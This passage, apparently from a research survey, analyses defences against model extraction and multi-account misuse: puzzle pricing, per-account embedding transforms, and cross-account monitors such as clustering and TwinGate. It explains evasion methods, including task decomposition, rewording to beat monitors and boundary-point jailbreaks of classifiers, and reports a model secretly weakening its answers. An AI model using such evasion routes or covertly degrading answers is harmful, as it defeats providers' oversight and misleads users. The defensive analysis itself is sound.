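To spare ordinary customers, Dziedzic and colleagues set the difficulty by how much an account's queries have revealed. They estimate this with PATE, a method from research on protecting training data. The provider splits its training data into parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on the label for every query. If nearly all agree, the answer hardly depends on any one part of the data and reveals little. A close vote means the answer depends on finer details and reveals more. The provider uses the votes only to measure what a query reveals, and the customer still gets the original model's answer.

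Suppose the winning label has *n₁* votes, each other label has *nᵢ*, and the provider adds random noise of size *σ* to the counts. The chance that the noise changes the winner is at most

½ · Σ erfc( (n₁ − nᵢ) / 2σ )

where erfc is a standard function that drops quickly towards zero as the gap between the votes widens. With 250 teachers and *σ* = 10, as in two of the tests, a vote of 150 to 100 gives 0.0002 and a vote of 130 to 120 gives 0.24. The higher this chance, the higher the query's privacy cost. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, queries with unrelated photographs had an average privacy cost of 0.53, compared with 0.26 for queries with digits.

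The provider adds each query's cost to the account's running total, then compares that total with what an ordinary customer would have reached after the same number of queries. If the two differ by *x*, the time needed to solve the puzzle grows as 1.0075^x, doubling every 93 units.

In their summary, Dziedzic and colleagues report that attackers need up to 100 times more computation and ordinary users up to twice as much, but their detailed results vary more widely. The last column shows how accurate a model trained on the answers would be.

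| Collection and sender | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Increase | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary customer | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 1.1 times | 98.4% |
| MNIST, attacker with similar digits | 8,000 | 59 seconds | 67 seconds | 1.1 times | 99.5% |
| MNIST, attacker with unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 289 times | 98.7% |
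| MNIST, attacker with artificial pictures | 2 million | 4 hours | 77 hours | 19 times | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 1.2 times | 65.7% |
| CIFAR-10, attacker with similar pictures | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 1.2 times | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10, attacker with pictures of other things | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 174 times | 87.8% |

The most accurate copies came from attackers who already had suitable pictures, and those attackers paid no more than ordinary customers. The privacy cost detects unusual pictures, so it can reveal theft only when the thief lacks suitable data.

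### What a new account resets

As built and tested, the defense sets puzzle difficulty by the account's running total, so a new account starts again with easy puzzles. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that an attacker still has to solve puzzles on every account, but this does little to deter an attacker who leaves each account before its puzzles become hard. In the MNIST test, the attacker using unrelated photographs exceeded the expected total by about 0.27 units per query, so the puzzle time would first double after about 340 queries. An attacker who switched accounts at that point would need 30 accounts for the whole attack, or $60 at the hypothetical $2 each.

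The attacker might not bother, because 5.9 hours of puzzles would cost only 59 cents at a hypothetical 10 cents an hour for a processor. The queries would cost $15 at the $1.50 per 1,000 that Google once charged. The 289-fold increase in time looks large mainly because the attack originally took 74 seconds.

Making every puzzle 1,700 times harder would raise the attacker's computing bill to about $1,000, but it would also increase the ordinary customer's added delay from ten seconds to almost five hours, or 1.7 seconds per query. Someone using stolen cloud accounts or other people's infected computers would still pay almost nothing. Customers with slow machines would wait longest, and Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that faster hardware gives an advantage. They also suggest replacing the calculation with a waiting time that special processor instructions can certify. This would save energy,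 but an attacker with many machines could wait on all of them at once.

For Sybil attacks, they propose a stateless version that sets each puzzle's difficulty by the privacy cost of that query alone. Opening a new account would then not help an attacker, because the same picture would bring an equally hard puzzle on any account. They left building and testing this version to future work, and their own figures suggest it would be difficult. On CIFAR-10, the attacker's pictures of other things had a privacy cost only about 18% higher per query than an ordinary customer's pictures. The running total lets this small gap build up until the puzzles become very hard. Without that total, puzzles hard enough to deter the attacker would probably be nearly as hard for everyone else.

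The running total can also be unfair to honest customers who send many queries. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, one attack's total after 24,000 queries was only 11% above an ordinary customer's, yet the puzzles made the attack take nearly eight times as long. A delivery company whose photographs were slightly blurrier than average could face the same delay. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, a customer with unusually easy pictures would also be delayed more.

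The provider keeps only one number per account, which is much better for privacy than storing queries. But measuring the queries increased the time to answer 64 pictures from 0.21 to 0.46 seconds on MNIST, and from 0.25 to 2.17 seconds on SVHN.

### Embeddings that differ by account

Some APIs use a model called an encoder to turn each input into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Similar inputs get similar embeddings. A clothing shop might send its photographs to the API and train a small classifier on the embeddings. An attacker can instead train a new encoder to reproduce them.

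In *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) designed a defence for these APIs. They assumed that a customer with one task needs embeddings from a small region of the encoder's range, while someone copying the encoder needs them from nearly all of it.

B4B first estimates how much of this range, the embedding space, each account has covered. It hashes embeddings into buckets in a way that tends to put similar ones together. For example, it can draw 12 random planes through the space and record which side of each plane an embedding falls on, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible buckets. The account's coverage *E* is the share of buckets its embeddings have reached. Customers with a single task had filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries. Varied photographs from ImageNet filled about 80% after 100,000 queries.

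The provider then adds random noise to the embeddings, with standard deviation

σ = λ · ( e^( ln(α/λ) · E/β ) − 1 )

In the main test, *λ* was 0.000001, *α* was 1 and *β* was 0.8. With these values, the noise is about 0.0002 at 30% coverage, 0.006 at 50%, 0.18 at 70% and 1 at 80%. Classifiers trained on the embeddings did no better than guessing once the noise reached about 0.5.

With only these two parts, an attacker could keep each account's coverage low by sending animals from one account, vehicles from another and buildings from a third. B4B therefore transforms each account's embeddings differently. Suppose the encoder turns a photograph into (0.2, 0.9, −0.4). One account might always receive the numbers in the order (0.9, −0.4, 0.2), and another in the order (−0.4, 0.2, 0.9). The clothing shop's classifier can learn from either order as long as the order stays the same. A copied encoder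 trained on both would have to learn two contradictory answers for the same photograph.

Other options include inserting constant values, converting the embedding to zeros and ones, and applying an affine transformation, which multiplies the embedding by a matrix and adds a constant to each number. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on the original embeddings was 90.4% accurate, compared with 90.2% after an affine transformation and 88.8% after conversion to zeros and ones. On SVHN, conversion to zeros and ones lowered accuracy by seven percentage points.

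### The queries needed to pool two accounts

To combine the answers, the attacker has to learn how to convert one account's embeddings into the other's. They send some of the same pictures from both accounts and fit a rule of the form

a ≈ M·b + v

where *a* and *b* are the embeddings of one picture from the two accounts, *M* is a matrix and *v* is a list of constants. The attacker pays for these overlapping pictures twice but learns about each of them only once. With *Q* queries in total, *K* accounts and *m* overlapping pictures per account, the number of different pictures is

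Q − (K − 1)·m

Dubiński and colleagues gave the attacker about 100,000 queries and used 10,000 overlapping pictures in the two-account test. The third column uses the same overlap for the other cases. The last column gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on the copied encoder's embeddings.

| Accounts | Queries from each | Different pictures | Accuracy with copied encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
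| 1, no defence | 100,000 | 100,000 | 68.1% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 12.0% |
| 2 | 50,000 | 90,000 | 39.6% |
| 3 | 33,300 | 80,000 | 33.9% |
| 4 | 25,000 | 70,000 | 34.0% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 32.7% |
| 6 | 16,700 | 50,000 | 26.6% |

With the same number of queries, two accounts achieved more than three times the accuracy of one. Adding more accounts mostly reduced accuracy, and Dubiński and colleagues report that ten would leave no usable data. But that result follows from the limits they set, under which ten accounts with 10,000 queries each would use all their queries on the overlap between accounts. An attacker who can open ten accounts can probably buy more than 100,000 queries.

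The overlap could probably be smaller too. The encoder in this test returned 2,048 numbers, so without noise, 2,049 sufficiently varied pictures would determine an affine conversion exactly, for the same reason that *d* + 1 queries solve a logistic regression. Even if each picture landed in a different bucket, they would fill only half the buckets, and at that level the noise is still about 0.006. Noise and uneven data would require some extra pictures. If each account used 3,000 queries for the overlap, ten accounts could still collect answers for 73,000 different pictures from 100,000 queries. The test does not establish that ten accounts are useless, though nobody has shown how good the resulting copy would be.

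Converting embeddings to zeros and ones discards information that no formula can recover. This transformation was the hardest to reverse, even with 10,000 overlapping pictures, but it also reduced customers' accuracy the most.

### What ADAGE's large ratios assume

*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2026) applies the same approach to graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network from each item's features and connections. For example, they can predict a research paper's subject from its text and the papers linked to it. The provider divides its training network into communities, which are groups of closely connected items. It assigns each query to the nearest community and tracks the share *τ* of communities that the account has reached.

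If the API returns embeddings, ADAGE adds noise in the same way as B4B. If it returns class probabilities, ADAGE swaps the predicted class's probability with that of a randomly chosen class, with probability

ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(10·(1 − 2τ)))

This is about 0.25% when an account has reached a fifth of the communities and 50% when it has reached half. On ACM, a network of 3,025 research papers, the defence cut a copied model's accuracy from 87.3% to 32.0% when the attacker collected embeddings from one account. Accuracy for customers working within one community was 87% to 89%, against 90% for the original model on the whole test set.

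ADAGE also transforms embeddings differently for each account. Xu and colleagues measured how long an attacker would need to convert the embeddings into a common form, and how accurate the copy would then be:

| Accounts | Time to convert | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 hours | 53.8% |
| 5 | 2.12 hours | 59.5% |
| 10 | 4.28 hours | 66.8% |
| 20 | 6.15 hours | 70.7% |

They calculate that with two accounts, this takes about 162 times as much computation as retraining the model, and with 20 accounts, 1,107 times as much. The defender's transformation takes less than 0.0001 seconds per answer.

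Dividing the hours by the ratios gives a retraining time of only about 20 seconds. The comparison also assumes that the attacker has enough labelled data to train a model from scratch, and an attacker with that data would have little reason to steal one. For a model that takes a month to train, 6.15 hours would be less than 1% of the training time. Converting a larger model's embeddings would probably take longer, but the tests don't show that conversion time grows as fast as training time.

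The ratios come from one small network, one type of model and affine transformations. They also apply to an attacker who sends 80% of their available items, because the conversion was too inaccurate with fewer. At a hypothetical $2 an hour for a graphics processor, converting the embeddings from 20 accounts would cost $12.30, less than the $40 cost of the accounts.

More accounts improved the copy here, whereas in the B4B test accounts beyond the second mostly made it worse. Even with 20 accounts, the copy remained well below the 87.3% that an attacker reached without the defence. This is evidence that the transformations hinder pooling, but it gives little support to the claim that adding accounts is self-defeating.

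### Customers with broad needs or several accounts

B4B and ADAGE both treat varied queries as a sign of a possible attack. A photo library that wants to make 100,000 varied pictures searchable would cover about as much of the embedding space as the ImageNet attacker, and by the end its embeddings would be too noisy to use. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that customers with diverse queries face stronger penalties, but they consider these customers rare. They tested users working across up to five communities, and accuracy for one type of model fell from 87.9% with one community to 85.8% with five. A search company or a bank looking for fraud across a whole payment network might need far more than five communities.

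Different transformations also cause problems when customers compare embeddings across accounts. A company might embed its documents through one department's account and search them through another's. The search looks for stored embeddings close to the query's embedding, but if the accounts use different transformations, even two embeddings of the same document will be far apart. A customer who replaces a lost account might have to pay to embed the whole collection again.

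The provider could give linked accounts the same transformation and measure their combined coverage. An attacker would then gain no extra coverage by asking to link accounts. But honest customers would have to tell the provider which accounts belong together before storing their embeddings.

An affine transformation can change which embeddings are closest to each other, even within one account, which matters for search. The published tests measured classifiers, which can adjust to this during training. Shuffling the numbers in each embedding preserves distances, but an attacker can match them up across accounts by comparing the results of a few shared queries. A random rotation, which Dubiński and colleagues mention but did not test, might be a better compromise because it preserves distances and angles, and reversing it should take about as many shared queries as reversing an affine transformation.

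### Why text is different

A provider can rearrange the numbers in an embedding differently for each account because they have no fixed meaning for the customer, whose own classifier learns how to use them. This doesn't work for words, which already have meanings. If the API returned "cat" to one account whenever it returned "dog" to another, customers would get wrong answers. If the provider supplied a key for translating the words back, the attacker would get the key too.

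The provider could give each account a different writing style, such as short paragraphs for one and numbered steps for another. But a student model can learn from both, and a correct solution to a maths problem remains correct in either style. Changes large enough to make the answers incompatible would probably make them less useful.

The same difficulty already arises with simple labels. ADAGE applies its account-specific transformations only to embeddings and two-dimensional projections of them. For labels and probabilities, Xu and colleagues suggest charging for what each query reveals, much like the stateless pricing that Dziedzic and colleagues proposed but did not test. The lossless sampling of Diao and colleagues works with text, but it takes the opposite approach and makes the answers given to different accounts repeat one another.

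## Finding one attack spread over many accounts

In a decomposition attack, every request looks harmless, and the harm comes from combining the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from a threat report in which fraudsters applied for remote jobs under false identities. They used language models to write cover letters and answer interview questions, as many honest applicants do.

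A filter that reads one conversation at a time can't reliably detect an attack spread over many accounts, however well the provider trains it. If each conversation contains one harmless question, the filter can stop the attack only by refusing questions that honest customers also ask.

### How much splitting a task helps

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume that the attacker has two models. One is a weak model without safeguards, which runs on the attacker's own computer. The other is the provider's strong model, which refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits the task into harmless-looking questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. The attacker's gain, called uplift, is

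Δ = r_attack − r_weak

where *r_attack* is the share of harmful tasks completed with the strong model's help, and *r_weak* is the share the weak model completes alone.

Earlier tests were poorly suited to measuring this because weak models could already do many of the tasks, and strong models answered many of the others without refusing. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 rewrite biology questions to make them harder and more harmful. They kept a question only if several strong models gave the same answer, a safety-trained Claude model refused to answer, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the questions passed, leaving 50 in biology and some in cybersecurity.

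GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and the researchers' improved decomposition attack raised it to 50.6%. Decomposition beat jailbreaks only against well-guarded models. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, the best jailbreaks reached 88.7% and decomposition reached 82.0%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers were lucky guesses. The weak model alone did about as well as guessing, so the attack's real uplift against GPT-5 is smaller than the rise from 1.3% suggests.

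Decomposed tasks were also harder to detect than jailbreak prompts. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, an open safety filter, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the pieces of decomposed tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

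### Memory that stays with one account

The researchers then had the detector keep up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, drawn from a history of 10 to 400, and a language model judged them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, where an attacker can use harmless questions to push out the suspicious prompts. But enough harmless questions still caused many more false alarms.

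*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) records what each user has obtained instead of the user's prompts. Experts list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the answers and marks each capability as present or absent. The system adds the capabilities marked present to the user's inventory and never removes any, so harmless sessions can't dilute the evidence. It flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen share of the capabilities required for any one attack.

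In a test of 336 scenarios, this method caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session alone. A detector similar to the buffer of suspicious prompts caught 72.0%, a three-point difference that could easily be chance. The inventory's detection rate fell less when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, the inventory caught 66% of attacks and the buffer caught 43%.

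Both designs assume that the provider can trace all of an attacker's requests to one user. Suppose an attack requires four capabilities and the provider flags anyone who has two. An attacker who obtains one capability through each of four accounts is never flagged. Keeping a single inventory for all customers wouldn't help, because a million customers would soon obtain all four capabilities between them, and the system would flag everyone. The provider needs a way to decide which requests from different accounts belong to the same attack.

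### Grouping requests from different accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group requests by meaning. Their monitor is for language-model agents and works in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor, a language model that reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An encoder turns the conversation so far into an embedding.
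3. The system compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or opens a new one if none is close enough.
4. The cluster stores suspicious entries, removes duplicates and ranks the rest by score.
5. If the evidence passes a threshold, a language-model judge reads the most suspicious entries together and decides whether to allow the new request.

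The rule for choosing a cluster is

j* = argmax_j (e · c_j)

where *e* is the new embedding, *c_j* is the centre of cluster *j*, and *j** is the cluster with the highest similarity. If e · c_j* is below a threshold *τ*, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins cluster *j**, whose centre moves slightly towards it.

A request can reach the judge because its own score is high, though too low for outright refusal, or because its cluster has accumulated enough evidence. A cluster has enough evidence when at least *k* of its entries exceed a minimum score and its *k* highest scores add up to more than a set total.

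Suppose *τ* is 0.70 and the judge reviews any single request that scores at least 0.80. It also reviews a cluster when four entries score at least 0.35 and the four highest scores total more than 1.80. An attacker sends four requests from accounts A, B, C and D, and an unrelated customer sends one in between.

| Account | Suspicion score | Similarity to nearest cluster | Result | Total of the cluster's four highest scores |
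|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.22 | Opens cluster 1 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.81 | Joins cluster 1 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated customer | 0.05 | 0.30 | Opens cluster 2 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.77 | Joins cluster 1 | 1.35 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.84 | Joins cluster 1 | 1.90 |

The request from D triggers a review, although no single score comes near 0.80. Opening new accounts doesn't reset the total. But the provider has already answered the first three requests, so the judge can withhold only the fourth answer. Four honest customers working on similar security problems could also produce these scores, and the judge would have to tell them apart from an attacker.

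The computation for each request is

T = O(1) + O(d·M + M·log M) + q·C

O notation describes how the work grows. O(1) is the ordinary monitor's fixed amount of work. The middle term covers comparing the embedding with every centre and sorting the results, where *d* is the length of the embedding and *M* is the number of clusters. *C* is the work of running the judge, and *q* is 1 if the request goes to the judge and 0 otherwise.

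If each embedding has 1,000 numbers, comparing a request with 5,000 clusters takes about 5 million multiplications, while comparing it with a million earlier conversations would take a billion.

### What the clustering monitor caught

To test the monitor, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack in which a weaker model supervises several copies of GPT-5.2. The supervisor receives the full hacking task, but each copy receives only a small part of it, described as ordinary engineering work. The supervisor solved none of ten hard exercises alone, and 36.7% to 40.0% of them with help from the copies. The researchers then mixed conversations from such attacks with harmless coding and web conversations.

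| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | False-block rate per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the same false-block rate, clustering caught about 11 percentage points more of the attacks hidden in the larger background of harmless traffic, or about five more of the 50 attack tasks tested. The researchers repeated the test with five samples of harmless traffic, but this doesn't show how the monitor would perform against other attacks.

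An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may already have most of the answers by then. At the setting that caught 85.0% of attacks, time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, which may still be enough to do serious damage. An ordinary monitor caught 68.3% of attacks, with a time to detection of 37.2 steps. Missed attacks count at their full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks.

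For about 99% of requests, the clustering monitor added negligible delay. The longer delays fell mainly on requests that went to the judge.

### Two months of attempts to defeat it

Six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attack attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker normally couldn't.

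The researchers found that renaming files or describing a task in different words could spread one attack over several nearby clusters, so that none gathered enough evidence. They therefore had the monitor consult a set of related clusters for each request. Ambiguous entries also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms, so the researchers removed duplicates and ranked entries by suspicion.

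*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) reports that two detectors that relied only on language models lost roughly half their recall (the share of attacks they caught) after another model reworded attacks spread over several sessions. All the models were versions of Claude, so the loss might differ with other models.

The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, although it was not designed to. People developing a jailbreak try many variants, and they often reuse earlier ones after switching accounts. Each attempt may look only moderately suspicious, but the judge reads several together. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. A longer history within the same conversation helped only up to a point.

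This is useful when accounts are easy to open, because a failed attempt from any account adds evidence against the next attempt. The attacker can avoid this by making each attempt look different, but that takes more work than opening an account.

The monitor caught 528 of 644 sessions in which the attackers tried to mislead the judge with text such as faked approvals. It also caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation, though with so few sessions the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and partly complete a task. There is also a mathematical limit on what any such monitor can detect if the provider can't link accounts.

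### Too many false alarms for automatic bans

At a false-block rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them. If ten attacks took place that day and the monitor caught 65.8% of them, it would wrongly interrupt more than 2,200 conversations for every attack it caught.

The test conditions were much easier than this. In one example from the study, 272 attack conversations were mixed with 27,200 harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly interrupt about 400 harmless conversations. Even if it also interrupted all 272 attacks, only about 40% of its interruptions would be correct.

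As with content filters, customers who work in security would probably be wrongly blocked most often. The test used a monitor for hacking, but its harmless traffic came from coding and web tasks. According to the judge's instructions, the test policy may block legitimate defensive work. A service with many security customers could therefore have a higher false-block rate than in the test.

These figures rule out closing accounts automatically. Refusing one request is less damaging, since an honest customer can rephrase it, but 14,700 interrupted conversations a day would still annoy many people. Human review would avoid some of this harm, but at five minutes each, 14,700 conversations would take 1,225 hours, or the full working day of about 150 people. Reviewers also can't stop an attack that finishes before they read the case.

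Reviewing clusters of flagged conversations instead of individual ones could reduce the work. If each cluster held 20 conversations, there would be 735 clusters, which eight people could review in a day at the same five minutes per cluster. It is unknown whether false alarms would cluster this way. A sensible compromise would be to let the monitor pause risky actions automatically and have a person decide before anyone loses an account.

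### Recognising a shared purpose

Grouping queries by their ordinary meaning works only if the pieces of an attack resemble one another. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to place pieces of the same harmful task close together even when the pieces are about different subjects. Their system uses no account information and compares each query with one record shared across all users.

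TwinGate has two encoders. One represents what a query literally says. The other represents its likely purpose. Sun and colleagues trained this purpose encoder on thousands of harmful tasks that language models had split into pieces. For the encoding *z* of one harmful piece, the training error is

L = −(1/|P|) · Σ_{p in P} log( e^(z·z_p/τ) / Σ_j e^(z·z_j/τ) )

*P* contains the other pieces of the same task, and *j* runs over all the other queries in the training batch, including harmless ones. The constant *τ* controls how strongly the error responds to differences in similarity.

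Suppose a batch contains one matching piece and two harmless queries, all with a similarity of 0.2 to *z*. With *τ* = 0.1, the error is log 3, or 1.10. If training raises the similarity of the matching piece to 0.8, the error falls to about 0.005. The formula pulls pieces of one attack together and pushes harmless queries away from them. It never pulls harmless queries towards each other, because that could make unrelated customers look like one attacker. When the researchers removed this asymmetry, the system performed much worse.

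For each new query, TwinGate first looks for an earlier one with nearly the same literal meaning. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision, so a common harmless question doesn't become suspicious through repetition. Otherwise it compares the new query's purpose with those of earlier queries and refuses the new query if its similarity to any one of them exceeds a threshold. In one test, the first refusal came on average at request 2.65, so the attacker typically received one or two answers first.

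TwinGate stopped at least one piece of more than 76% of the attacks, with a false-block rate below 0.2% per request. The 1.47% figure counts conversations, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. At 0.2% per request, a conversation of seven or eight requests has about a 1.5% chance of at least one wrong refusal, if errors are independent. The two studies also used different attacks and harmless traffic, so they don't show which system is more accurate.

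The rate of false matches may be higher for some honest customers. Sun and colleagues removed harmless queries that a safety filter had flagged, probably including many legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. A busier service would also produce more false matches, as with the shared stores for images.

Sun and colleagues also tested TwinGate against attackers who adapted. An automated attacker succeeded about 99% of the time without a defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Rewording every piece raised the 9% to 16%, and an attacker with a copy of the purpose encoder reached 18%. Further attempts barely helped, because TwinGate stored the failed ones and used them to recognise later pieces.

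The system handled more than 1,700 queries a second on four graphics processors, and 99% of queries took less than 300 milliseconds. A provider can run it while the main model reads the query, which hides most of the delay.

Memory is a tighter constraint. The test system could hold about 6 million queries, so at 1,000 queries a second it would fill up in 100 minutes. Merging similar entries reduced storage to an average of one entry for every four queries while preserving most of the accuracy, which would extend the time to nearly seven hours. A larger system could keep queries for longer, but a patient attacker could spread the attack over weeks.

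### Flags at the wrong moment

Even a monitor that can read a whole attack often flags it at the wrong point. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026) assembled about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work and tested 17 monitor configurations. In each harmful transcript, they marked the window from when the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the attacker's goal. A flag counted as well timed only if it fell inside this window.

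One monitor that read the whole conversation flagged 95.6% of the decomposition attacks, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 16.6% of attacks. The best result for timing was 49.5%, from a monitor that extracted suspicious passages and then judged them. These figures allow up to 10% of harmless conversations to be blocked. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves.

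An early flag on a real attack may be welcome, but honest people take the same preparatory steps. Pramod and colleagues also tested transcripts in which the agent refused at the moment it would first have done harm. Most of the models they tested as monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, even when told to judge the agent's actions. Acting on these flags would mean interrupting or investigating people whose requests the agent had already declined.

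Each attack in this benchmark fits in one transcript, so it doesn't test monitoring across accounts, but it suggests that an attack would still be difficult to judge after all its pieces were gathered. Time to detection can hide that difficulty because it rewards earlier flags whether or not the evidence justified them. The benchmark also has weaknesses, since one model wrote all the agents' actions and other models, not people, marked where the harm began.

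### Reading customers' conversations together

A monitor that works across accounts has to keep a record, unlike a stateless filter, and it makes decisions about one customer partly from what others wrote. Pramod and colleagues call monitors a surveillance mechanism over users' interactions. In the clustering monitor, the judge reads excerpts from several sessions together, which could include confidential work from two rival companies.

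Storing embeddings instead of text reduces the exposure, but anyone with access to the store could still check whether it contains a particular document, as with Blacklight's hashes. The judge also needs readable text, so a provider that kept only embeddings would have to drop the judge or accept much weaker evidence. Deleting entries sooner protects customers better, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that keeping users' data indefinitely would violate privacy principles.

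Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider agrees not to keep their queries and answers after processing them. A stateless filter can still check these exchanges, but the provider can't add them to a shared record unless the contract makes an exception for safety monitoring. If an attacker sent four pieces of an eight-piece task through such an account, the monitor would have only the other four to compare. A reseller with a zero-retention contract could hide many attackers.

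The provider could exclude such customers from the riskiest features, or ask them to agree to a short retention period for suspicious exchanges only. It might also process each exchange immediately and keep a much smaller record, such as Isak and Dressman's inventory. A list of 200 yes-or-no marks takes up 25 bytes and includes none of the customer's words. But it describes what the customer did, so a strict contract might forbid it. It also can't help with an attack that the experts didn't foresee, because the original text is gone.

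Privacy-preserving summaries are another option. A language model describes each conversation without names or other identifying details, the system groups similar descriptions, and staff see only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic's Clio works broadly in this way. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues say that Clio can reveal coordinated abuse, but that its developers published no quantitative evaluation of how well it does so.

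The minimum group size protects individuals because a description shared by hundreds of people reveals little about any one of them, but it also hides small attacks. If staff can see only groups of at least 100 accounts, they could clearly see a distillation campaign that uses thousands of accounts but would miss a decomposition attack that uses eight. Lowering the minimum to eight would expose that attack, but it would also expose private information about any eight customers who asked about the same thing.

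## What the service does after a flag

When a filter or monitor flags an exchange, the provider must decide how to respond. That choice affects how much an attacker learns about the filter, how badly a false alarm hurts an honest customer, and whether the attacker can escape the consequences by opening another account.

| Response | What the attacker learns | What a wrongly flagged user suffers | Does it still work against a new account? |
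|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | The query crossed the filter's boundary | Loses one answer, but can rephrase or complain | Yes, the same filter reads every account's queries |
| Ban | Roughly how many flags the provider tolerates | May lose a working product and stored data | No, unless the provider can link the accounts |
| Delay for extra checks | Something looked suspicious, judging by the wait | Waits longer | Yes if the query caused it, no if the account's history did |
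| Answer from a weaker model, with a notice | The same as from an open refusal | Gets a poorer answer and knows it | Yes |
| Secretly weakened answer | Little, until they test the answers | Gets a poorer answer and may rely on it | Yes |
| Hold for human review | Little until the decision | Waits for hours or days while a stranger reads the exchange | Yes, as long as the reviewers can keep up |
| Retrained filter | An attack that used to work has stopped working | New refusals of similar harmless queries | Yes |

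### A refusal is also information

An attacker can tell from a refusal or an answer which side of the filter's boundary a query fell on. An image classifier that returns only labels gives the same kind of feedback, and attackers can find adversarial examples with that alone if they send enough queries.

The same is true of text filters. In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. They reported that an automated search had defeated two leading deployed classifiers using only feedback on whether each query was flagged. The search took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier and 800,000 against OpenAI's, all from accounts exempt from bans. They concluded that providers can't rely on judging exchanges one at a time and should also examine flags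 in bulk.

A provider can try to hide its decisions from users, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the model's 319-page safety document, Fable would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Researchers and developers objected within hours because users could receive a deliberately poor answer without knowing it. Anthropic apologised and, according to the programmer Simon Willison, promised that flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal.

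Keeping a drop in answer quality secret probably hurts honest users more than attackers. An attacker can detect the drop by including questions with known answers, while an honest user usually asks because they don't know the answer, so they are less likely to notice.

The service can also make its feedback less reliable. Davies and colleagues report a preliminary finding from Anthropic that randomly using one of two similarly trained classifiers may make the attacker's search harder, even though each is vulnerable by itself. The attacker can't be sure whether a change to the query helped or a different classifier checked it. An honest customer who repeats a borderline question might also get a refusal one time and an answer the next.

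### Weaker answers, delays and human review

Sending a flagged query to a weaker model limits the damage from a false alarm. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, flagged cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, with a notice and a label showing which model answered. API customers get a refusal unless they set up this switching themselves. OpenAI has also rerouted suspected cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.2, according to its *Cyber Safety*.

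If the service sends a flagged query to a weaker model, the attacker gets only what they could have had by asking that model directly. This is a good response if the weaker model is safe enough for the question, and it works the same on every account. Anthropic makes an exception for attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which it blocks outright.

Wrongly flagged users may have trouble working out what caused the flag. Anthropic's classifiers also read files and web search results, so a document that somebody else wrote can cause the switch to a weaker model. The conversation then stays with that model until the user switches back, and the same text may set off the classifiers again.

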